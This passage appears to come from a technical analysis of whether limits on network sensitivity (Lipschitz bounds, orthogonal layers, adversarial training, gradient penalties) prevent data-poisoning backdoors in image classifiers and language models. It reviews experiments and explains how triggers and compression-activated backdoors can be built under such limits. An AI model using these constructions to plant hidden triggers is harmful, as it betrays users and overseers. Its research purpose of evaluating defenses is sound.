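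Huster and colleagues also proved that classifiers with strong certificates exist for any data whose classes are separated. If images with different labels are always more than *c* apart, there is a function that equals 1 on every image of one class and −1 on every image of the other, with a slope never above 2/*c*. It classifies every training image correctly, and changing one of those images by less than *c*/2 does not change its classification.

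The proof doesn't require the labels to be correct, so the same construction also fits patched images with planted labels. If the smallest gap between differently labeled images is 2.6 after these are added, the slope is 0.77, and the function protects every training image, patched or not, against changes of up to 1.3. Huster and colleagues warn that such a function probably generalizes poorly to new images, but a trigger is a simple enough feature that a much simpler function is enough to detect it.

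### How far a word moves a text

Language models represent each token by a vector called an embedding. If all embeddings have length 1, replacing one token with another moves the input by √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the distance is usually close to 1.4, whether the new token is a trigger, a digit or the word "not".

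Longer triggers need less slope because they move the input further. Replacing ten tokens moves it by √10 × 1.4, or about 4.5, so a ten-token phrase needs about a third of the slope that a single "not" does. Inserting a phrase instead of replacing text shifts every later token, which increases the position-by-position distance further. Related tokens can have similar embeddings, and distinguishing them takes more slope. If the angle between the embeddings of two digits is 60 degrees, they are only 1.0 apart, so telling them apart takes more slope than detecting a nonsense word whose embedding is unlike any other.

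The table gives the smallest *L* that allows a swing from 99 percent confidence in one of two answers to 99 percent in the other.

| Change to the input | Distance | Smallest *L* |
|---|---|---|
| One white pixel on a black background | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| One token replaced | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Color patch, 27 values changed by 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Ten tokens replaced | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Nearest CIFAR-10 image of another class, for 95 percent of images | 4.6 or more | 1.4 or less |
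| Color patch, 27 values changed by 1 | 5.2 | 1.3 |

In theory, an image classifier with *L* = 2 could keep most ordinary distinctions at 99 percent confidence while ruling out such a swing for the faint patch or the single pixel, but not for the high-contrast patch. In text, tightening the bound would block the effect of "not" before it blocked the ten-token phrase. It would also block retrieval of one item from a long list first, because a single token can decide the answer.

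These figures also depend on having a bound for a language model. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A trigger detector with no amplification

A network doesn't have to amplify anything to respond to a patch. Take a 3-by-3 checkerboard with five white squares and four black ones, which has 15 color values of 1 and 12 of 0. Let *v* be a direction with entries of 1/√27 at the white values, −1/√27 at the black values and 0 in the rest of the image, so that its length is 1. The inner product *v*·*x* measures how well the corner of an image matches the pattern. It is 0.29 for a plain gray corner, 0.58 for a plain white one and 2.89 for the trigger. The detector subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU:

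$$g(x)=\max(0,\;v\cdot x-1)$$

The function *g* outputs 0 for any plain corner and 1.89 for the trigger. It is 1-Lipschitz because *v* has length 1 and neither the subtraction nor the ReLU can increase a distance.

The last layer passes this signal to the logits through another vector of length 1. Against a single known rival class, the best vector raises the target's logit and lowers the rival's by the same amount, which moves the margin by √2 × 1.89, or 2.7. The inequality allows 3.7 from a gray corner, and the threshold accounts for the difference. In a ten-class problem, the target's logit has to exceed the highest of the other nine. The best vector then has an entry of 0.95 for the target and −0.105 for each of the others, and it moves all nine margins by about 2.0.

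Averaging this detector with a clean 1-Lipschitz classifier plants the backdoor. The average is also 1-Lipschitz, and the trigger determines the prediction whenever the clean classifier's margin is below 2.0, which corresponds to a certified radius below 1.4. Real margins are usually much smaller. Certifying a radius of 108/255 requires a margin of only 0.6 in a 1-Lipschitz network. The network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) classified 81.6 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but could certify only 42.5 percent at that radius. That paper attributes the small margins to the limited capacity of Lipschitz networks.

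Depth doesn't help the defender either. Once the detector outputs 1.89, later layers can carry that signal in a separate channel with a gain of exactly 1, and near-isometry even guarantees that the signal gets through them.

The ReLU is not an isometry, but the detector can use sorting as its nonlinear function instead. The layer sorts the pair made up of *v*·*x* − 1 and a channel that always holds 0. The larger number is the detector's output, and the smaller one keeps what the ReLU would have discarded. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so the Jacobian of this step has all its singular values equal to 1, and a strictly isometric layer can therefore contain the detector. Of the four premises, the example counts most against premise (a), because the response to this trigger needs no more steepness than every isometric layer already has.

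### Dividing the logits

An even simpler way to make a backdoored classifier satisfy a bound is to divide its output by its Lipschitz constant. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that if a classifier *g* has a Lipschitz constant of *L*, then *g*/*L* is 1-Lipschitz. Like rescaling the weights of a plain ReLU network after training, this doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, so clean accuracy, attack success rate and the distance to the nearest adversarial example all stay the same.

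A bound on sensitivity by itself puts no limit on which decisions a classifier can make. Béthune and colleagues proved that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce practically any boundary between two classes, and they trained a network to fit a nearly fractal boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it got 99.96 percent of them right. A network that can memorize random labels has enough capacity to learn a triggered rule, such as classifying any image that contains a certain patch as a truck.

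Yet a bound does affect training. Chiron and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 under different limits, and it reached 63.1 percent accuracy with *L* = 1 and 86.7 percent with *L* = 32. Dividing the second network's logits by 32 would give a 1-Lipschitz network with the same accuracy, so good 1-Lipschitz solutions exist, but training with *L* = 1 did not produce one.

The reason is that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, remains substantial when the right answer wins by only a small margin. For two classes the loss is log(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), where *m* is the margin in favor of the right answer. It is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and still 0.44 at a margin of 0.6. An unconstrained network can always lower the loss further by scaling up its logits, and Béthune and colleagues proved that its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit if the loss is to approach zero.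 A 1-Lipschitz network can't keep scaling up its logits, so training may increase the margins on examples it gets right even if it then makes more mistakes.

A single number can undo this effect. Multiplying the margin by a factor τ inside the loss, which Béthune and colleagues call the temperature, is equivalent to allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. With a well-chosen temperature or a similar adjustment to the loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network of theirs reached 88.2 percent on CIFAR-10. (Chiron and colleagues divide by their temperature instead, so theirs runs in the opposite direction.)

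Therefore, calling a network 1-Lipschitz does not fully describe a defense, because something else must fix the scale of the logits. This could be a fixed temperature in training or a rule at deployment, such as rejecting every answer with less than 99 percent confidence. The table above depends on such a rejection rule. Without it, an attacker succeeds even if the target class wins by only a tiny margin.

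With a fixed scale, the bound does limit confidence, but it does so on all inputs. In experiments by Chiron and colleagues, the average confidence of the network with *L* = 1 was 23 points below its accuracy. They explain that if the right answer changes sharply between nearby inputs, a network with a low *L* has to smooth out the change and spread its probability over several classes. This would weaken the effect of a trigger that changes the input only slightly, but it would equally weaken a legitimate distinction between two similar images.

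### Limits that come from the layers

Engineers usually enforce a bound layer by layer, which can exclude functions that the end-to-end bound would allow. Huster and colleagues gave the example of the absolute value function, |*x*|. Its output never changes faster than its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), but the product of that network's layer norms is 2. They proved that no ReLU network computing |*x*| can achieve a smaller product when each layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of its weight matrix.

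The proof measures how much a function's slope varies along a line through the input space by adding the sizes of all the changes in slope to the absolute slope at each end. For |*x*|, the slope changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at each end, so the total is 4. A ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to *k* can reach a total of at most 2*k*, so representing |*x*| needs *k* to be at least 2. A sine wave has an infinite total, so no network with finite *k* can match it, even though its Lipschitz constant is also 1.

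By the same count, this layer constraint restricts some useful functions more than it restricts a one-sided trigger detector. The detector's response is flat and then rises with slope 1. Its slope changes by 1 and ends at 1, for a total of 2, which fits within *k* = 1. A response that rises and then falls again has twice that total. If the response alternates many times, as computing parity can require, every turn adds to the total.

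Huster and colleagues extended their result to the spectral norm by assuming that it never exceeds the largest row sum. This assumption fails for a column of two ones, which has a largest row sum of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives a sound result for the spectral norm. It covers networks with one output, spectral norms of at most 1, and activation functions like ReLU or tanh that act on each number separately, never decrease and have slopes of at most 1. If such a network has a slope of exactly 1 at almost every input, it must be linear. A ReLU passes on a signal at full strength only when the signal is positive, and a ReLU whose input is always positive acts as a linear function.

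This theorem still allows the detector, whose slope is 0 for most images, but it restricts networks that try to use all the sensitivity the limit permits. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits with a limit of 10, and the largest gain they measured was closer to 8. Under tight limits, up to about 10 percent of the units were always active.

Their remedy was GroupSort, the sorting function used above, which divides a layer's numbers into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting the pair *x* and −*x* and keeping the larger gives |*x*| with no excess in the norms. They proved that networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a bounded region. In a test of three-layer networks on 128-dimensional cone-shaped functions, where a perfect score is 1, ReLU networks scored 0.51, networks that sort pairs scored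 0.87, and networks that sort whole layers scored 1.00. Sorting networks with orthogonal weights also appeared to stay close to dynamical isometry throughout training, which ReLU networks cannot do.

Part of the proof can also be used to build a backdoor. Running two sorting networks side by side, sorting their two outputs and keeping the larger gives a combined network that obeys the same limit. If one network computes an ordinary score for the class "truck" and the other detects a patch, the combined network outputs the ordinary score unless a patch pushes the detector's output above it.

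The theorem assumes row-sum limits on most layers. Anil and colleagues left open whether it also holds when one limits the spectral norm of every layer instead, though in practice they found no function that such networks failed to approximate. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) extends the reply to Huster and colleagues by showing that ReLU networks with suitable residual connections can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, calculated how large a sorting network has to be. For a function of two variables with two bounded derivatives, halving the error takes about twice as many weights, and the Lipschitz bound can stay fixed. Up to logarithmic factors, no comparable family of networks does better.

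These results should reassure anyone who worries that constrained networks are too weak. But they also mean the proposal against backdoors can't rely on that weakness, because a more expressive constrained network can also express more triggers.

### Where rarity comes in

A Lipschitz constant applies equally to every pair of inputs, whether the pair occurs daily or never. A behavior's frequency matters only through its effect on training. The following is an argument about what training should do, not an experimental finding.

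Suppose a share *p* of the training examples has a feature that moves the input by a distance *d*, in a direction that nothing else uses. The network can respond with a slope *s*, which moves the margin by *sd*, and training charges a penalty of λ for each unit of slope. The part of the objective that depends on *s* is

$$p\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-sd}\right)+\lambda s$$

Starting from *s* = 0, a small increase in slope lowers the loss at a rate of *pd*/2 and raises the penalty at a rate of λ, so the network learns the response only if *p* exceeds 2λ/*d*. With λ = 0.01 and a distance of 2.6, the threshold is about 0.8 percent. A backdoor with a poison fraction of 10 percent survives, while one with 0.1 percent disappears. The penalty also removes any useful distinction that matters in 0.1 percent of the examples and needs the same slope, such as the one between two drugs with similar names. A penalty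 on the square of the slope shrinks a rare response to a size roughly proportional to its frequency instead of removing it.

A second effect works in the same direction. Under cross-entropy, each example influences the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to wrong answers. If an unconstrained network gives 99 percent probability to the right answer on common examples, each of them has an influence of 0.01, while a poisoned example it has not yet learned has an influence of nearly 1. If 1 percent of the examples are poisoned, the two groups have about equal total influence. If a limit on *L* holds the confidence on common examples down to 40 percent, each one keeps an influence of 0.6, and together they outweigh the poisoned examples by about 60 to 1.

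Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to separate two classes, each with 90 percent of its points in a large cluster and 10 percent in a small one. The network fitted the small clusters at a high temperature, but at a low temperature it left them unfitted, as if they were noise. This toy problem has no trigger, but it shows that a tight limit can remove the rarer pattern first, even when that pattern is correct.

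The argument is much weaker for a hard cap than for a penalty. A cap on the spectral norm has no effect until a layer reaches it, and it limits each direction separately, so using one direction at full gain doesn't reduce the gain available in another. The directions do share a limit at the output, where the margin's gradient has a length of at most √2*L*. But lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so a trigger that uses 10 percent of the allowed length in a direction perpendicular to the rest leaves 99.5 percent for everything else. The cap would therefore put little pressure on training to remove the trigger, however rare it is.

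### Bounds on changes to the weights

The same inequality works better against backdoors that respond to a change in the network itself. Users often compress a network before running it. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, pruning sets some of them to zero, and low-rank approximation discards the weakest singular directions of a weight matrix. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, studied backdoors that stay dormant until compression, chiefly low-rank approximation, activates them.

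The researchers first trained image classifiers normally, then continued training with a 4-by-4 white square added to 20 percent of the images. For those images, the training objective rewarded the correct label in the full network and the attacker's label in the compressed one. In VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the final layer has ten singular values. With all ten in place, the attack success rate was 10.1 percent, about the same as for a correct classifier, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. Removing the two smallest singular values raised the success rate to 96.2 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.9 to 85.1 percent.

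Their formula for the final layer explains how so small an edit can do this. If *z* is the vector entering the layer, removing the singular values after the *k*th lowers the margin by

$$\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i\,(\delta\cdot u_i)(v_i\cdot z)$$

Here σᵢ is a singular value, *v*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are its input and output directions, and δ is the vector with 1 for the correct class and −1 for the competing class. The label flips if this sum exceeds the original margin. In the full network, then, the two weakest directions kept the triggered images in the correct class. A cap on the largest singular value would not have changed those directions.

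The attack also worked on the language model Phi-2, though the results were less clear-cut. Its success rate was already 45.5 percent at the full rank of 2,560 and rose to 86.0 percent at rank 1,500, while clean accuracy fell from 84.0 to 77.5 percent.

For changes to the weights in any number of layers, Evans and Tanner proved a bound of the familiar form. A change Δθ can flip a decision with margin γ only if

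$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,L_\theta\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$$

where *L*θ limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights for a fixed input. They tried it on one image and a network with a pruning-activated backdoor. The margin was 2.55 and *L*θ about 564. Pruning 10 percent of the weights could move the margin by at most 1.6, so a flip was impossible. At 17 percent the label did flip. By then the bound allowed a change of 73, but the margin had moved by only 5.4, so the bound was loose by a factor of more than ten. They also estimated *L*θ from the network's response at particular weights, which does not strictly limit its response along the whole path between the two versions.

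Even a loose bound can be useful for compression, because the user chooses the compression and can compute the size of the change in advance. With an input trigger, the attacker chooses how far the trigger moves the input and can increase that distance with a brighter patch or a longer phrase. But the guarantee for compression covers only inputs whose margins the user has measured, and a user who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered inputs to measure.

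## Training on poisoned data with and without limits on sensitivity

A bound on sensitivity still allows many triggers, but a model trained under the bound might not learn them. Only experiments on poisoned data can show whether it does, and few of them limit sensitivity. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) comes closest to a direct test.

### The nearest direct tests

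Weng and colleagues stamped a 3-by-3 patch on 5 percent of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks with several defenses against adversarial examples and measured how each defense affected the backdoor. One defense was a Lipschitz penalty, a training term that penalizes differences between class scores for changing steeply with the input at the training images. Another was interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each training image that contains the scores as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The network is trained to keep the correct class ahead throughout that range. This gives a proven bound from input to output, but only around individual images.

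| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Lipschitz penalty | 99.3% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz penalty | 88.2% | 75.6% |
| MNIST, second network | Standard | 99.4% | 36.3% |
| MNIST, second network | Interval bounds | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, second network, 0.5% poisoned | Standard | 88.7% | 81.8% |
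| CIFAR-10, second network, 0.5% poisoned | Interval bounds | 50.8% | 100% |

The Lipschitz penalty cut attack success by two thirds on MNIST but raised it on CIFAR-10. The penalty was too weak to test the proposal fairly, because adversarial examples still fooled both networks on every test image.

Interval bounds limited the network's sensitivity. For 84.1 percent of the MNIST test images, they guaranteed that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, would alter the label. Yet the backdoor became far more reliable. The guarantee doesn't cover a patch that turns black pixels white, because that changes each of them by 1.

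Weng and colleagues used a clean-label attack, in which they patched only images that already belonged to the target class and left the labels alone. A network can fit such an image without using the patch, because the content already supports the label. An unconstrained network has plenty of fine texture to rely on. A tightly constrained one can make little use of faint texture, but a high-contrast patch still changes its scores a lot for a given slope. The limit therefore made the trigger more useful relative to other features, which is the opposite of premise (c), that training under the constraint removes triggers first. The result may not carry over to attacks that plant wrong labels, because the network has to use the trigger to fit those.

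No published experiment seems to train a network with orthogonal or norm-capped layers on poisoned data from the start and report both clean accuracy and attack success. *CROW* (2024) aims for near-isometry, but in language models that already contain a backdoor. It trains them further on clean text with adversarial perturbations and penalizes differences between the internal states of consecutive layers. The penalty is meant to stop the trigger's signal from compounding, on the assumption that a layer whose output stays close to its input must have a gain near 1.

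That assumption does not hold in general. The function *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*) never differs from *x* by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 11. Perturbing the inputs during training makes such steepness less likely near the clean texts but doesn't rule it out elsewhere. Because *CROW* repairs a finished model, it can't show whether near-isometry would have kept the model from learning the backdoor.

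Indirect evidence also comes from Muon, a training algorithm that orthogonalizes each update to a weight matrix so that the update has about the same strength in every direction. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam, the usual choice. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), Muon also memorized corrupted data more accurately than two standard algorithms, and started doing so much earlier. Neither result tests the proposal, because Muon doesn't constrain the singular values of the weights themselves. But both make it less plausible that equalizing singular values hinders the learning of rare patterns.

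### Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Adversarial training is a less formal but much more common way to limit sensitivity. At each step, the algorithm looks for a small change to every training image that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed images. Granziol points out that for small changes, this amounts to penalizing the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input.

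It made Weng and colleagues' backdoor much stronger. On CIFAR-10, attack success rose from 64.1 to 99.9 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 90 to 79.3 percent. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, attack success rose from 3.9 to 65.4 percent. With a one-pixel trigger, success on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1 to 69.8 percent, and with the patch and only 1 percent of the images poisoned, it rose from 15.2 to 88.9 percent. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure of distance and in networks with twice as many filters per layer.

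Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore features that small changes can erase. On CIFAR-10, each pixel could change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. A high-contrast patch survives any such change, so the training favors it. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) preferred the narrower claim that robust networks more readily pick up triggers consistent with the labels to the claim of a general trade-off.

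Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the size and type of the changes matter. With a clean-label patch on 0.5 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, attack success rose as the limit per pixel grew and was still 100 percent at 12/255. At 16/255 it dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70 percent. The drop may depend on how many images carry the patch. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues poisoned ten times the share of images and used a different network. Their attack still succeeded every time at 16/255, with a clean accuracy of 62.8 percent.

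Spatial adversarial training, which shifts pixels instead of changing their values, worked much better against patches. It cut attack success from 100 to 3 percent and clean accuracy from 94.8 to 84.2 percent. Random shifts that lowered clean accuracy about as much left attack success at 45 percent. Gao and colleagues suspect that the adversarial shifts distort the patch, so the network learns not to rely on its exact shape. Spatial training defends against only one kind of change, and it worked poorly against a trigger that blends a faint picture into the entire image. Ordinary adversarial training with a limit of 4/255 cut that trigger's success rate from 98.5 to 4.6 percent.

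A defender who does not know the trigger can combine the two methods. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues' combination lowered average attack success from 97.2 to 2.4 percent and average clean accuracy from 94.4 to 81.6 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, accuracy under the simplest patch attack fell from 76.7 to 55.9 percent. These are some of the best results for any defense that limits sensitivity during training, but accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points.

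Adversarial training can also make a later defense more effective. Neural cleansing reconstructs possible triggers from a trained network and trains the network to ignore them. When the trigger was a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10 images, neural cleansing reduced attack success from 99.7 to 39.3 percent in a normally trained network and from 92.7 to 1.2 percent in an adversarially trained one. Weng and colleagues used wrong labels for the first network and correct labels for the second, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

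More recent work has mostly refined these findings. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), five studies generally found that some adversarially robust models are more vulnerable to backdoors. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), describes a 2024 method by Zhao and Wressnegger that first separates out suspicious training images and then uses adversarial training. Because the separation step deals with the poison directly, the method's success would be little evidence about the effect of limiting sensitivity.

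Fast adversarial training, which takes less computation than standard adversarial training, sometimes fails abruptly, and the network loses its robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this to a mechanism much like a backdoor, created by the training itself. The affected networks contain weights far from their layer's average, and the paper proposes a constraint that suppresses them.

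For language models, adversarial training often means searching for prompts that provoke bad behavior and training the model to respond well to them. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), this hides backdoors instead of removing them. But this kind of training puts no general limit on the model's sensitivity to its input, so the finding is weak evidence about whether such a limit would remove backdoors.

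### A flat spot at the trigger

Granziol's input-gradient penalty acts on steepness more directly. Its theory uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts by adding up an input's similarities to the training examples:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad k(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$$

Each example adds a bump of width ℓ to the prediction, and fitting the data sets the heights αᵢ. Suppose an attacker places *m* poisoned examples at nearly the same point, all with the target label 1. At a triggered input a distance *r* from that point, they raise the prediction by

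$$\Delta f=\frac{m}{c+m}\,e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$$

Here *c* is the number of training examples times the strength of the ordinary penalty on large coefficients. If *c* is 50, 50 poisoned examples produce half the maximum effect and 450 produce 90 percent of it.

Differentiating gives the law that ties the attack's effect to the mark it leaves in the curvature of the loss:

$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

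When the attack has a tenth of its full effect, the mark it leaves is only a hundredth of its full size, so the attack can begin to work before the mark is distinguishable from the background. If *r* is much smaller than ℓ, which Granziol calls the near-clone regime, the mark nearly disappears even when the attack has its full effect.

If the prediction follows a bump of height 1 and width 1, a triggered input 0.1 from the top gets a prediction of 0.995, and the slope there is only 0.1. If the clean version of the input lies 3 units from the top, its prediction is 0.01 and the slope is 0.03. A detector that measures slopes at these two inputs finds almost nothing. But the prediction rises by 0.98 over the 2.9 units between them, so the average slope is 0.34, and the bump's maximum slope is 0.61. An end-to-end bound of 0.3 would rule out this bump. A global limit therefore still works in the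 near-clone regime, where local detection fails.

In a deep network, the near-clones are in the internal features rather than the pixels. Granziol measured this on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the data poisoned. The average features of clean images from one class were 5.9 units from those of the target class, and adding the trigger reduced the distance to 1.6, with similar drops for the other classes. The steep part of the response is therefore in the layers that move a triggered image across this gap, and an end-to-end bound on sensitivity also covers those layers.

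### Gaps in the proofs

The law describes only one of the two terms in the loss's second derivative. The other is the prediction error multiplied by the second derivative of *f*, which isn't zero at the top of a bump. If the poison has reached 90 percent of its effect and the input is 0.1 from the top, this second term is about ten times as large as the first. It is roughly the same in every direction, so it doesn't reveal the trigger's direction, and the attack remains hard to detect. But the total curvature vanishes only if the model also fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly.

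The theorem behind the "unavoidable" trade-off is about how closely the model can fit its training data, including the poisoned examples, which a defender wants it to fit badly. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy on clean test images. Regularization often improves test accuracy even though it worsens the fit to the training data.

The appendix proves a version of this theorem in which the bumps get wider, a change that Granziol equates with a stronger penalty. Widening the bumps moves weight from fine patterns to broad ones while keeping the total constant, so the model fits the broad ones better, contrary to the appendix's argument that it fits every pattern less well. For example, suppose a broad pattern has a weight of 1.5, a fine one has a weight of 0.5, and the ordinary penalty is 0.5. The model reproduces 75 percent of the broad pattern and 50 percent of the fine one. If the weights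 shift to 1.8 and 0.2, the model reproduces 78 and 29 percent. If the normal classes follow the broad pattern and the poison follows the fine one, this stronger penalty helps both safety and accuracy. The theorem does not settle whether real triggers are finer than useful distinctions, which is premise (a).

Another theorem states that the penalty makes sensitivity shrink exponentially along the directions that the poison uses. Its proof includes only the penalty's effect on training and omits that of the ordinary loss, which rewards the network for responding to the trigger. The full statement can't be right in general, because if sensitivity could never increase in any direction, a network that began almost flat would never learn anything. The proof supports a weaker claim, that the penalty pushes sensitivity down while the ordinary loss pushes it up. Only experiments can show which effect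 is stronger.

### The gradient penalty in deep networks

Granziol trained 110-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two kinds of trigger. One was a small L near a corner of the image, which the published code draws with three white pixels by default. The other slightly warped the whole image. In the main experiments, the program reselected the images to poison in each epoch, or pass through the data. With a poison fraction of 2 percent, about 84 percent of the eligible images therefore carry the trigger at least once in 90 epochs.

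Stronger penalties lowered both attack success and clean accuracy, though for the warp trigger, attack success fell more. Random cropping and flipping of the training images offered little protection alone, but combined with the penalty they forced the attacker to poison a much larger share of the data. The penalty also made the L-shaped trigger easier to find in the curvature of the loss. When 1 percent of a fixed set of CIFAR-10 images was poisoned, the best match between the trigger and any principal direction of the curvature rose from 0.50 without the penalty to 0.94 with it.

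The clearest figures are for the L with a poison fraction of 2 percent and with cropping and flipping:

| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Granziol does not name the dataset for these runs, but it is almost certainly CIFAR-10. Networks of this type normally score in the 70s on CIFAR-100, so they would not reach 84 percent there under a strong penalty. On CIFAR-10, they normally reach about 94 percent. The results include no run without the penalty, but the one network that resisted the attack scored nearly 19 points below that normal CIFAR-10 accuracy.

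Its resistance did not last with longer training. After 450 epochs at the same penalty, attack success had risen from 6.6 to 70.7 percent, and accuracy was 4 points higher. These results were almost the same as those for the 30,000 penalty after 90 epochs, about 79 percent accuracy and 71 percent attack success. Longer training helped slightly at other settings. With the 30,000 penalty, the longer run matched the attack success of the shortest run with the weakest penalty, and its accuracy on clean images was 1.4 points higher.

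The revival has at least two possible explanations. A longer run shows the network five times as many poisoned images. The penalty may also weaken during training because it applies to the slope of the loss rather than the slope of the class scores. With two classes, the slope of the loss is the slope of the margin multiplied by the probability of the wrong answer. If the margin has a slope of 10, the loss has a slope of 0.1 at 99 percent confidence and 0.001 at 99.99 percent. Greater confidence can therefore remove most of the penalty without any reduction in the margin's slope.

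The figures above do not support Granziol's conclusion that the penalty and data augmentation together produce the first known networks "immune to data poisoning". At 90 epochs, the penalty suppressed the backdoor much more than it hurt accuracy, which favors premise (c), but at 450 epochs most of this selectivity was gone. An attacker could also respond by poisoning more images.

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) tested other forms of regularization, and all but one also affected attack success more than accuracy. Logit squeezing, which penalizes large class scores, was among the methods that lowered average attack success.

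### How a network learns a trigger detector

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger has to be when few training examples carry it. Their model is a single neuron that can respond to an input in a straight line and also quadratically along one direction, *u*:

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c$$

The data form two clouds of points, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in the trigger direction, and relabels them as the other class.

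If the neuron can use only the linear part, training gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to πα. A triggered input lies a distance α along that direction, so the output changes in proportion to πα². With the quadratic part, training without poison leaves the curvature β at zero, but training with poison makes it proportional to πα². The output change scales with β times the squared distance, so it is proportional to πα⁴. To keep the effect constant as the poison gets rarer, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2) in the linear case but only π^(−1/4) in the quadratic case.

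Suppose the center of each class lies 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary, so that a clean classifier is right 93.3 percent of the time, and the attacker wants 90 percent success. The formulas for rare poison then give

$$\alpha_{\text{linear}}\approx\sqrt{6.3/\pi},\qquad\alpha_{\text{quadratic}}\approx(12.6/\pi)^{1/4}$$

When 1 percent of the training data is poisoned, the trigger has to move an input by 25 standard deviations in the linear case and by 6 in the quadratic case. When 0.01 percent is poisoned, it has to move the input by 251 and 19 standard deviations, respectively. Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case.

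The same formulas give the detector's slope. For 90 percent success, the trigger has to lower the neuron's output by about 1.28. Over 6 standard deviations, this takes an average slope of 0.21. The output follows a parabola, which ends twice as steep as its average, so the slope at the trigger is about 0.43, slightly less than the ordinary classifier's slope of 0.46 between the two classes. With 0.01 percent of the data poisoned, the slope at the trigger is 0.14, while with 10 percent it would be roughly 0.77. In this model, backdoors need steeper responses when more of the data is poisoned, because an attacker with few poisoned examples has to use a trigger that moves the input further. This is a problem for any defense that expects rare triggers to have the steepest responses.

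The evidence for the two laws is fairly narrow. Seddik and Seddik checked them with image collections such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they drew the test points from bell curves fitted to the images. They also fixed *u* at the best direction for detecting the trigger. When the neuron had to learn *u* as well, it reached 60 to 95 percent of the best possible overlap with the trigger. They did train an actual network both with nearly frozen features and with features free to adapt. The network with adaptable features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction.

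They present the result as a mechanism behind Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 poisoned documents suffice for language models of very different sizes. The result explains only part of that finding. The poison fraction in those experiments fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so under the π^(−1/4) law the trigger would have needed to be 2.2 times as strong for the largest model, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen it.

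### The price of slowing feature learning

If adaptable features make backdoors easy to plant, a constraint that slows feature learning should make planting them harder. In the example above, freezing the features would force an attacker who poisons 1 percent of the data to use a trigger four times as strong. Freezing doesn't reduce clean accuracy there, but only because a straight line separates the two classes. If one class lay near the center and the other far out on both sides, a linear classifier could not separate them properly, and the quadratic part would also have to help classify clean data.

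Real tasks seem closer to this second case. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested smaller networks as a related remedy in federated learning, where many participants train one model together. Smaller text models were harder to backdoor but less accurate at their main task.

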